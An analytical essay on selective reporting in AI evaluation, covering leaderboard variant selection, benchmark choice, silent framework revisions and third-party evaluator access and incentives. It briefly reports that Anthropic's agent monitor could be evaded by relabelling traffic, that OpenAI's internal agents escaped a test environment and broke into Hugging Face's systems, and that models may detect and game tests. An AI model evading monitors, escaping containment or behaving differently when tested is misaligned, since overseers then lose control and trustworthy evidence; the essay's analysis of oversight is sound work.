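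The arithmetic supports much of this objection. If a model's opponents are as strong as it is and there are no ties, its score after n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Cohere's identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which also implies a standard error of about 11 if those are 95% intervals.

On average, the highest of 27 normally distributed scores is 2.0 standard errors above the mean. So if all 27 variants are equally good and the developer publishes only the best score, that score is too high by an average of 22 points after 1,000 votes, or 13 after 3,000. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the same calculation gives 14 points, close to Arena's 11.

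Luck alone cannot produce the larger gains in the paper. The variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 for 20 variants to yield a 50-point gain, and about 65 for 10 variants to yield a 100-point gain. With a standard error of 11, most of that spread has to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Cohere's two different variants were 38 points apart, a little over two standard errors of the difference, so that gap was probably more than luck.

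### What a reader can correct

A reader who knows that there were 27 equally good variants can correct for the selection by subtracting 22 points from the best score, as in the earlier best-of-five example. The corrected score has a standard error of about 5.5 points, compared with 11 for a single score reported without selection.

If the variants differ in quality, their number alone does not determine how much of the published score's lead over the developer's typical variant is real and how much is luck. The table splits the average lead into these two parts, assuming that quality, meaning the score a variant would get with unlimited votes, is normally distributed across the 27 variants and that each variant receives 1,000 votes.

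| Standard deviation of true quality | Lead over the typical variant | Real | Luck | Error if she subtracts 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 | None |
| 15 | 37 | 24 | 13 | 9 points too low |
| 25 | 55 | 46 | 9 | 13 points too low |

The more the variants differ in quality, the less of the winner's lead is due to luck, and the more a reader who assumes they are identical will underrate the winner. She could work out the right correction if she saw all 27 scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 27 points and each has a standard error of 11. The variance due to quality is then 27² − 11², or 83% of the total, so she should estimate the winner's true lead over the average at 83% of its measured lead.

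Arena argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument for someone choosing between released models, because any part of the lead that reflects real quality belongs to the model she will use. It is weaker for someone who wants to know which developer is ahead, since Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a developer with weaker models on average can overtake a stronger one that enters a single model.

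Even someone who saw all 27 scores could not tell whether the winner is more useful or has only been tuned to please Arena's voters. Meta's published score raised this problem. Arena said in April 2025 that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement quoted by the software blogger Willison, 2025). Arena said it would add the version that Meta had released for download.

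### How the leaderboard's rules have changed

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Selection doesn't inflate the fresh votes, because the developer has already chosen which variant to release. If Arena pools 1,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, an average excess of 22 points falls to 7.

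LMArena's (2025) September policy has a broader but vaguer rule. It covers every model that a developer tested anonymously before release, however few the variants, but the score stays preliminary only until "enough" fresh votes have arrived.

Other changes concern data release and model identity. In *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of its policy, LMArena promised to list retired models from June 2025 and to share all votes behind the public leaderboard from July. It would label models that had never appeared on the leaderboard "anonymous" in any data it released, so outsiders still could not match private variants to developers. In later versions, LMArena promises to share only a fraction of the data.

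Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) lets a developer publish a model's score up to two weeks before releasing the model. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This requirement directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, but only for early listings.

The most recent version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, sets no fixed limit on them and does not require anyone to publish their number. Developers can also withdraw an unreleased variant before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on retracting scores and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. With three equally good variants, the average excess after 1,000 votes would be 9 points. Arena has a commercial interest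 in how it treats developers. According to its *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations, including to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

### Which tests developers report

Models on a leaderboard all face the same kind of test, but in a release report the developer also chooses the tests. Looking for overlap between reports is one way to exclude tests that only one developer favours. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected every benchmark in the headline tables of five release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and kept those that at least two of the reports cited. This method cannot detect a benchmark that all five developers ran and left out.

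*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party, not necessarily the developer. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% on benchmarks for agentic tasks, in which a model acts with some independence, and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Of 50,461 individual records, 96.5% lacked some of the minimum information needed to reproduce a result. These counts cover only published results, so they don't show how many tests developers ran without publishing the results.

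Missing details matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer usually wants a low score and can get one by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none. Two of the weakest areas were example questions and the conditions under which the developer had tried to draw out the model's abilities, which a reader needs to judge whether a low score means the model is safe or the test was too lenient.

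### Changes between releases

Earlier reports give readers a rough idea of a developer's choice set. If a developer published a safety test for its last model and omits it for the next, a reader can reasonably ask what happened. Suppose that in the running example a developer drops the test for innocent reasons 20% of the time, and otherwise runs it and hides any failure. A safe system then has no published result with probability 0.28, and an unsafe one with probability 0.68. A missing result therefore lowers a reader's probability that the system is safe from a prior of 0.5 to 0.29, but only if the reader notices that the test is missing.

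*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results, six compare safety results between versions and six document substantial new testing for major releases. But it found no public mechanism that ties these results to the model users get. Google and Anthropic, for example, both offer model names that automatically switch to newer versions. A user may therefore read an accurate report about a model she is no longer using.

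Developers also revise the documents in which they promise to run tests. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will test and how it will respond to the results. For each commitment that was dropped or weakened, it checked whether the company's changelog or announcement mentioned the change. OpenAI, for example, had said it would continue to enable outside research and government access for model releases. The later version of its framework contained only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and neither the changelog nor the announcement mentioned the difference.

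Another framework had required a comprehensive assessment when effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, increased fourfold. Its replacement requires a risk report every three to six months. The announcement gave the new schedule but didn't mention that the compute trigger had been removed. The study first classed this change as silent, then reclassified it as partly announced when the analysis was repeated, so some of its classifications are matters of judgement. Some companies were open about weakening their rules. One changelog lists a change in the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

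### Training for the published tests

A developer can publish every result and still mislead readers if it trains its model mainly for the tests it expects to face. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator that wants good performance on every task that matters to society but knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know others, and it chooses how to train its model after hearing how the evaluator will pick the tests.

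For example, suppose four tasks are equally important, the developer has 100 units of effort, and the model's score on a task is the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluator knows only two of the tasks. If it announces that it will test both, the developer puts 50 units into each. The model scores 7.1 on those two and zero on the others, for an average of 3.5 across all four. If the evaluator instead secretly picks one of the two, and the developer thinks all four tasks are equally likely to be tested, the developer puts 25 units into each and the average rises to 5. The average rises even though the evaluator could not have tested two of the tasks.

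Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best outcome if the evaluator does not know every task. With a single secret draw, the loss to society is at most

4B × the distance between the developer's beliefs and the true importance of the tasks.

Here B is the largest difference that the choice of model could make to any task's score. The distance is the total variation distance, which ranges from zero to one. It is zero if the developer expects each task to come up in proportion to its importance. The loss cannot exceed B, so this guarantee is informative only if the distance is below a quarter. In the example, the secret draw works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

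That mistake is hard to sustain. A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to test several, but each round of testing shows the developer more of what the evaluator knows. If the developer starts with correct beliefs about importance and sees k tasks in each of t rounds, out of M tasks in total, the bound on the loss becomes

4B × kt / (kt + M).

With 1,000 tasks and 50 tested each month, this bound exceeds B from the seventh month on and so guarantees nothing. Testing fewer tasks each month would slow the leak but make the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues find that an evaluator can restore the incentive in the long run if it keeps discovering new tasks, but that drawing fresh questions from the same distribution is not enough.

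Here the principal's side hides the test from the agent, whereas in most of the earlier models the agent hides tests or results from the principal. Readers can still see the score and, afterwards, the tasks behind it.

### Private benchmarks in a simulated market

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate what happens when many parties respond to benchmarks at once. Their computer simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Consumers choose models partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the models' true abilities in six areas, such as coding, safety and communication.

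The study compares public benchmarks with private ones, where the evaluator withholds the questions and the weight given to each ability. Making benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction for most benchmarks but widened it for a few. The effect depended on which abilities the private weights favoured, so secrecy does not help much if the hidden test gives weight to abilities that users do not need.

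The simulation includes selective reporting because a developer's published score is always its highest so far. If a developer tested an unchanged model 40 times on the same benchmark, its published score would be about 2.2 standard errors above the model's true score. Selective reporting can therefore cause some of the gap between scores and satisfaction even if no developer adapts its training to the benchmarks.

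The simulation has one mode in which companies and institutions follow fixed rules and another in which language models make their strategic decisions. Dave and colleagues base their statistical claims on the fixed-rule mode, which they can run many times, and use the language-model mode mainly to examine reasons and check the direction of effects. An effect that reverses between the modes would depend on how the simulated actors make decisions. They present all their results as hypotheses to test because they chose the abilities, the consumers' needs and the scoring rule themselves.

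### How people use partial information about AI quality

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between AI systems when they know nothing, something or everything about the systems' quality. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, ten each on spotting skin cancer, approving loans and identifying fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer on their own or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer.

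Good systems were right 90% of the time. The rest, which economists call *lemons*, were designed to be right only 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on a benchmark, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. A final group, which faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of the data behind each system, so they could identify the good one with certainty.

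The table shows how much participants could have gained from delegating and how much they did gain from seeing accuracy. Earlier studies suggested participants would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with high accuracy is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when accuracy is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
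| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Participants who saw accuracy chose better systems when they delegated, but how often they delegated did not change significantly. With three lemons, they picked a lemon about as rarely as the information allowed. With six, they picked one about 15 percentage points too often. With nine, even a system with high accuracy was usually a lemon, and participants would have done better relying on themselves.

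Full disclosure had the largest effect. With nine lemons, it added 3.0 correct answers per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. But participants delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating to that system.

The gains from partial disclosure depended on every system in a group showing the same kind of information, a rule that real developers seldom face. Under that rule, low accuracy was always visible and always identified a lemon. A developer that chose what to report would leave out a low accuracy score, and users would have to treat its absence as a warning. Results from the group that saw only names are not encouraging, although its task was different. Even with feedback after every decision, these participants learned little about how common lemons were,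 and they delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

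## What third-party evaluators of AI systems disclose, and what the models imply

When an outside organisation tests a developer's model, the public no longer depends entirely on the developer's account. But the outsider can run only the tests that the developer makes possible, so there are two layers of delegation.

In the first layer, the principal is a regulator, a customer or the public, and the agent is the evaluator, which picks the tests and writes the report. The evaluator has no model to sell, but it wants the developer to invite it back and sometimes to pay it. In the second layer, the evaluator is the principal and the developer is the agent. The evaluator has to reach a judgement from what the developer lets it see. The developer largely fixes the evaluator's choice set by deciding which version of the model the evaluator may test, with what tools and for how long, and whether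 it may look at internal records.

In the earlier models of permitted tests, the principal or a neutral designer drew up the list. In AI evaluations, this is usually done by the developer, the party that most wants a good result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers control the terms whether they agree to an outside evaluation or commission and pay for it. It cites reports of developers that limited evaluators' access to details of the AI model and demanded results at very short notice.

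Developers also keep this discretion in their published safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for third-party replication, partly because the developer promised outside tests of its safeguards only where it judged them warranted.

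The same dependence arises when a public body buys software. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on the outside company FAST Enterprises for data about the agency's own algorithm. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which hindered later audits.

### What evaluators could and could not do

Most outside evaluators have tested versions of a model through a programming interface, without seeing the developer's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe two exceptions from 2026, which they call *embedded assessments*. In these, evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

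In March, one member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found, for example, that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so it was no longer monitored. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

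METR and Redwood Research carried out the other assessment at OpenAI in July and August, after internal agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators had six days on site.

A third case comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks at who controls evaluation infrastructure. One of its examples is Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents.

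| Assessment | Access | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | One person, three weeks, part of the agent-monitoring system | Coverage of other internal activity |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days on site | Evaluators could not query the model involved or directly reach relevant infrastructure data |
| Kenya in the joint test | Through the exercise itself | The public record gives no duration or renewal terms |

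METR reported the limits of the OpenAI investigation, including its heavy reliance on AI agents that were often unreliable. Disclosing such limits matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. If a serious weakness is present with probability 0.5, and an evaluator with full access would find it 80% of the time, a report of no weakness lowers the probability to 0.17. If poor access cuts the evaluator's chance of finding the weakness to 30%, the same report lowers the probability only to 0.41. A reader who doesn't know that access was poor will underestimate the probability of a weakness, even if the report is accurate.

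### The evaluators' own conditions

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Dave and colleagues list METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio among the Forum's eight founding members. The conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

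SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, has published how it applies the standard. It commits to disclosing something under each of the four headings that apply to any delegated test.

| What an agent can disclose | What SecureBio undertakes to publish |
|---|---|
| Results | The results it obtained |
| Test design | The tools, settings and software around the model |
| Test record | Which evaluations it ran |
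| Choice set | Which configurations of the model it had, for how long, and whether this was enough |

The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal. It has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm, and states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

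SecureBio says publicly that it asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, though it does not promise to list the requests they refuse. A reader who knows about this request, and sees that the report covers only the filtered version, can infer that the developer did not provide the other one. Publicly announcing a standard request therefore lets readers detect some refusals that nobody reports.

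SecureBio publishes its own report on an assessment when it considers disclosure appropriate. For its other assessments, the developer's report may be the only public account. Readers therefore cannot tell how many assessments SecureBio has done by counting its reports.

### What the pledges and laws settle

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Charnock and colleagues welcome the pledges but treat most of the practical terms as open, including how long assessments last, who decides when they happen and what the public learns. The options they list for public disclosure range from no information to a detailed report.

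They recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would give evaluators whatever they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. It could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions mattered. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations.

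US legislators have mostly focused on who may evaluate and which developers need an evaluation. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators can earn a state designation, but no developer has to use them |
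| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | The state may pick up to five evaluators for a voluntary pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months |

Only the Illinois law requires outside scrutiny. According to Charnock and colleagues, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the relevant section of the law. That section requires the developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that promised few outside tests and kept its promise might therefore pass that part of the audit.

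Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The European Commission can also evaluate models. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that define this access as covering model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's employees can reach. If the Commission adopts the rules in that form, a developer will no longer be able to fix the choice set when the Commission evaluates its models.

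### When the evaluator sells its tests

An evaluator that depends on fees has its own reasons to prefer one test to another. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies an intermediary that designs a test and sells it to the owner of an asset. The intermediary can charge a testing fee to run the test and a disclosure fee to let the owner show buyers the score. At the start, the owner knows no more about the asset than the buyers do. Buyers pay the asset's expected value, and they cannot tell an owner who never had it tested from one who is hiding a bad score.

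In the paper's example, the asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average price is therefore 0.5 with or without a test, and the owner would be best off if it could prove that it had not bought a test.

Suppose the intermediary sells a test that reveals the true value, for a testing fee of 0.5 and no disclosure fee. In one equilibrium, the owner always buys the test, buyers assume that a silent owner has a worthless asset, and the intermediary collects the full 0.5. In another, the owner never buys the test, buyers pay 0.5 for an untested asset, and the intermediary earns nothing. Haghpanah and colleagues prove that any scheme that can earn the intermediary nearly everything can also earn it nearly nothing. They therefore look for the scheme that earns the intermediary the most in its worst equilibrium.

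The intermediary can guarantee itself some revenue because owners face the same temptation to test as sellers in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. As in the earlier seller example, if buyers pay 0.5 for an untested asset, a secret test is worth 0.25 to the owner, so the owner will buy one for a fee just below 0.25.

The intermediary earns more from a noisy test with a disclosure fee. Suppose each score is the asset's expected value, and the test gives 40% of assets a score of 0, 20% a score of 0.5 and 40% a score of 1. The intermediary charges just under 0.067 for the test and just under 0.33 for disclosure. The owner will pay for the test whatever buyers expect. Once buyers know this, they place a low value on an asset with no disclosed score, so the owner pays to disclose a score of 0.5 as well as a score of 1. The intermediary earns 0.067 from every owner and 0.33 from 60% of them, or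 about 0.27 per owner on average.

Haghpanah and colleagues show that the intermediary's best scheme always includes a disclosure fee and spreads the middle scores over a continuous range, following an exponential distribution. In the example, the test is free and disclosure costs just under 0.5. The test gives 37% of assets a score of zero. The other 63% score between 0.5 and 1, and their owners all pay to disclose. The intermediary earns about 0.32 per asset, nearly two-thirds of the asset's average value. A principal with the usual payoffs of +2 and −3 would gain 0.62 per system from these scores, compared with 1.00 from a test that reveals the truth, which would cost the intermediary no more to run.

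The paper does not discuss AI, so the rest of this argument is inference. A disclosure fee in effect depends on the result, because the owner pays it only when the score is worth showing. An evaluator that follows SecureBio's rule against such payments could charge only for running the test. Its guaranteed revenue is then highest if the test reveals the truth, because the owner is paying for the chance of a very good score. In the example, the evaluator's revenue falls from 0.32 to 0.25 and the test becomes perfectly informative. The rule therefore removes a conflict of interest and also gives the evaluator a reason to sell a more informative test.

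The model also suggests a drawback to publishing a list of all commissioned evaluations. An owner with no private information could then decline the test without penalty, and the evaluator would lose its customer.

That changes if the owner already knows how good its asset is. Haghpanah and colleagues contrast their model with Lizzeri's (1999), in which the owner has this knowledge and must publish any test result, and buyers can see whether the owner had the asset tested. Owners then buy the test because buyers would be suspicious of an untested asset, and the intermediary can take the whole surplus with a test that reveals almost nothing.

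According to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, a new US government programme has a similar disclosure rule: developers can submit models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for evaluation, and the institute will publish the results. The institute is not trying to maximise fees, so the worst outcome in Lizzeri's model need not occur. But buyers could still treat taking part as a good sign in itself, even if they learned little from the tests.

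### Who should pay

An evaluator barred from taking payment for good results can still worry about its next contract. One response is to make its funding independent of any individual developer. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the first contributions coming through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. Kalkar and colleagues also discuss a central fund, whose administrator would choose a second evaluator to examine disputed findings.

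ARC Prize, which verifies scores on its reasoning benchmarks, takes donations from laboratories whose models it tests. It says that the money does not affect verification, that all donor laboratories have agreed to its standard testing policy, and that it is recruiting academics to validate its process. A standard policy limits what any one donor can negotiate, but ARC Prize still depends on its donors as a group.

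A pooled fund would help most if it also took the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Otherwise, the developer could pick a lenient evaluator, which has the same effect as picking a lenient test, or commission several and publicise only the most favourable result.

### What a list of refused tests is worth

The models suggest that an evaluator should report which tests the developer refused. The running example gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. Suppose an evaluator always runs the usual test, which 90% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones pass. In half of its assessments, it also has the time and skill to run a second, independent test that is equally accurate, and it asks the developer for permission.

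The developer has already run the second test in private. In 30% of cases, it has a genuine security reason to refuse permission. Otherwise, it grants permission if the system passed and refuses if it failed. Half of the 1,000 systems are safe. The table covers those for which the evaluator can report a pass and no failure.

| What happened | Safe | Unsafe | Principal's gain from approving all |
|---|---|---|---|
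| The evaluator did not ask for a second test, and the system passed the first | 225 | 100 | +150 |
| The system passed both tests | 142 | 28 | +200 |
| The developer refused the second test, and the system passed the first | 83 | 72 | −50 |

If the report shows only results, the first and third rows look the same. A system with a single pass is safe with probability 0.64, so the principal approves them all and gains 0.30 per system. If the report also lists refusals, she approves the systems in the first two rows and rejects those in the third, and her gain rises to 0.35.

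Some developers with good security reasons for restricting access would then lose approval, which would encourage them to look for a safer way to grant it, such as letting evaluators work on site with company computers. Charnock and colleagues count stronger physical security among the main benefits of embedded assessment.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record its questions, methods and evidence needs before testing starts, then report separately on what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate result, so a developer could not improve its report by holding information back.

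A list of refusals is less useful if the evaluator leaves out requests it expects to be refused, because the report would then show a misleadingly clean record of cooperation. A public list of standard requests, such as SecureBio's, makes these omissions harder to hide.

### When publicity would discourage testing

Publishing more is riskier when the developer can decline the whole assessment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear embedded evaluators will come across improprieties that bring legal trouble or bad publicity. But an assessment can also find a weakness that the developer wants to fix. The models in earlier sections mostly leave out this benefit, because their tests can change the principal's decision but not the system.

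To illustrate the conflict, suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability 0.2. Leaving the flaw in place would cost the developer 40, and repairing it would cost 10. An assessment that is sure to find the flaw costs the developer 3.

| When the evaluator publishes the flaw | Cost of publicity | Developer's net gain from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.2 × (40 − 10) − 3 = 3 |
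| At once | 50 | 0.2 × (40 − 10 − 50) − 3 = −7 |
| After the repair | 10 | 0.2 × (40 − 10 − 10) − 3 = 1 |

The developer refuses the assessment if the evaluator publishes at once, unless a clean report is worth more than 8.75 to it. If the evaluator waits until the flaw is repaired, the developer can repair it and the evaluator can still publish. As in Herresthal's model, some privacy leads to more testing only because the agent cares about avoiding a bad outcome. A developer that expected others to bear all the harm from the flaw would gain nothing from finding it.

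Kalkar and colleagues suggest a procedure of this kind. The company could respond to the findings and correct the problem, the evaluator would retest, and any unresolved issue would stay visible in the record. The company and an oversight body would see the full report. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limitations.

Delaying publication of a flaw until after the repair is safer for the principal when she does not need the result in the meantime. If she is about to approve the system, she needs to know about the flaw before she decides.

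### When a required minimum works better

A principal who can enforce a testing requirement gains more from it than from learning that the developer refused the test. In the example with two tests, her gain is 0.44 per system if the developer must allow the second test whenever the evaluator can run it, compared with 0.35 if she only sees the refusals.

The difference must be weighed against the security risks. The requirement overrides genuine objections in 150 of the 1,000 assessments, so it is worth having if overriding one does less than 0.57 of harm on average, on a scale where approving a safe system is worth 2. Secure facilities and confidentiality duties reduce that harm, which strengthens the case for a requirement.

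Without a minimum, a developer could also stop early by ending an evaluator's access after a favourable first report. The annual audits in Illinois and the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend both limit this, although the Illinois audits don't start until 2028.

But if the tests were fixed and published, developers would have an incentive to train for them, which is the problem Truong and colleagues analyse. It therefore seems better to fix the areas tested and the evaluators' access than the exact questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest three areas as a minimum for managing the risks of AI that developers use internally: agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment throughout development. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private and compares how models perform on these and on the rest. It also reports only summary figures,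 so that developers cannot target individual tasks.

Someone other than the developer has to decide what the minimum includes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator set out the access it needs and that an oversight body judge whether the request is proportionate. The company could offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would settle any dispute. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to justify their data requests and lets companies propose other ways to meet them.

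Not every system needs this much scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another, and that only the first use may call for an independent evaluation.

### Where the models fit badly

Most of the models cover a single approval decision, but evaluators and developers deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that after each assessment a developer invites the evaluator back with probability 0.9 if its assessments are favourable, but 0.5 if it is known for critical reports. The expected number of further assessments is nine in the first case and one in the second. An evaluator can therefore have a strong reason to be lenient even if no payment depends on its results.

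Reputation, however, gives evaluators a reason to be strict if readers can tell which ones are lenient, because a developer gains little from a favourable report that nobody believes. But readers may be slow to learn this, as they rarely find out what an evaluator missed. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the few qualified evaluators also often share professional and social circles with developers' staff, so they may overlook the same risks even when they aren't trying to please the developer.

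The models also assume that an agent withholds a result because it is unfavourable, but some AI evaluation results are dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, it still allows "selective disclosure", meaning withholding details about chemical, biological, cyber or similar dangers that could help someone misuse a model.

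An evaluator is most likely to have hazardous details to withhold when a model has succeeded at a hazardous task, so a redaction can be a bad sign about the model even if everyone acted honestly. The evaluator can make the redaction easier to interpret by publishing its conclusion without the method, and by stating whether the withheld material would change a reader's view.

Evidence about AI is also less verifiable than the theoretical models assume. A developer may be unable to forge an evaluator's score, but the score depends on how hard the evaluator tried to bring out the system's abilities, and that effort is difficult to prove. An evaluator that relies on the developer's documents can verify even less. A finding can go out of date when the developer changes the AI model or the software around it, so Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a stated version and use.

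*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an advanced system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even a complete and honest test record could then be a poor guide to what the system does in use.
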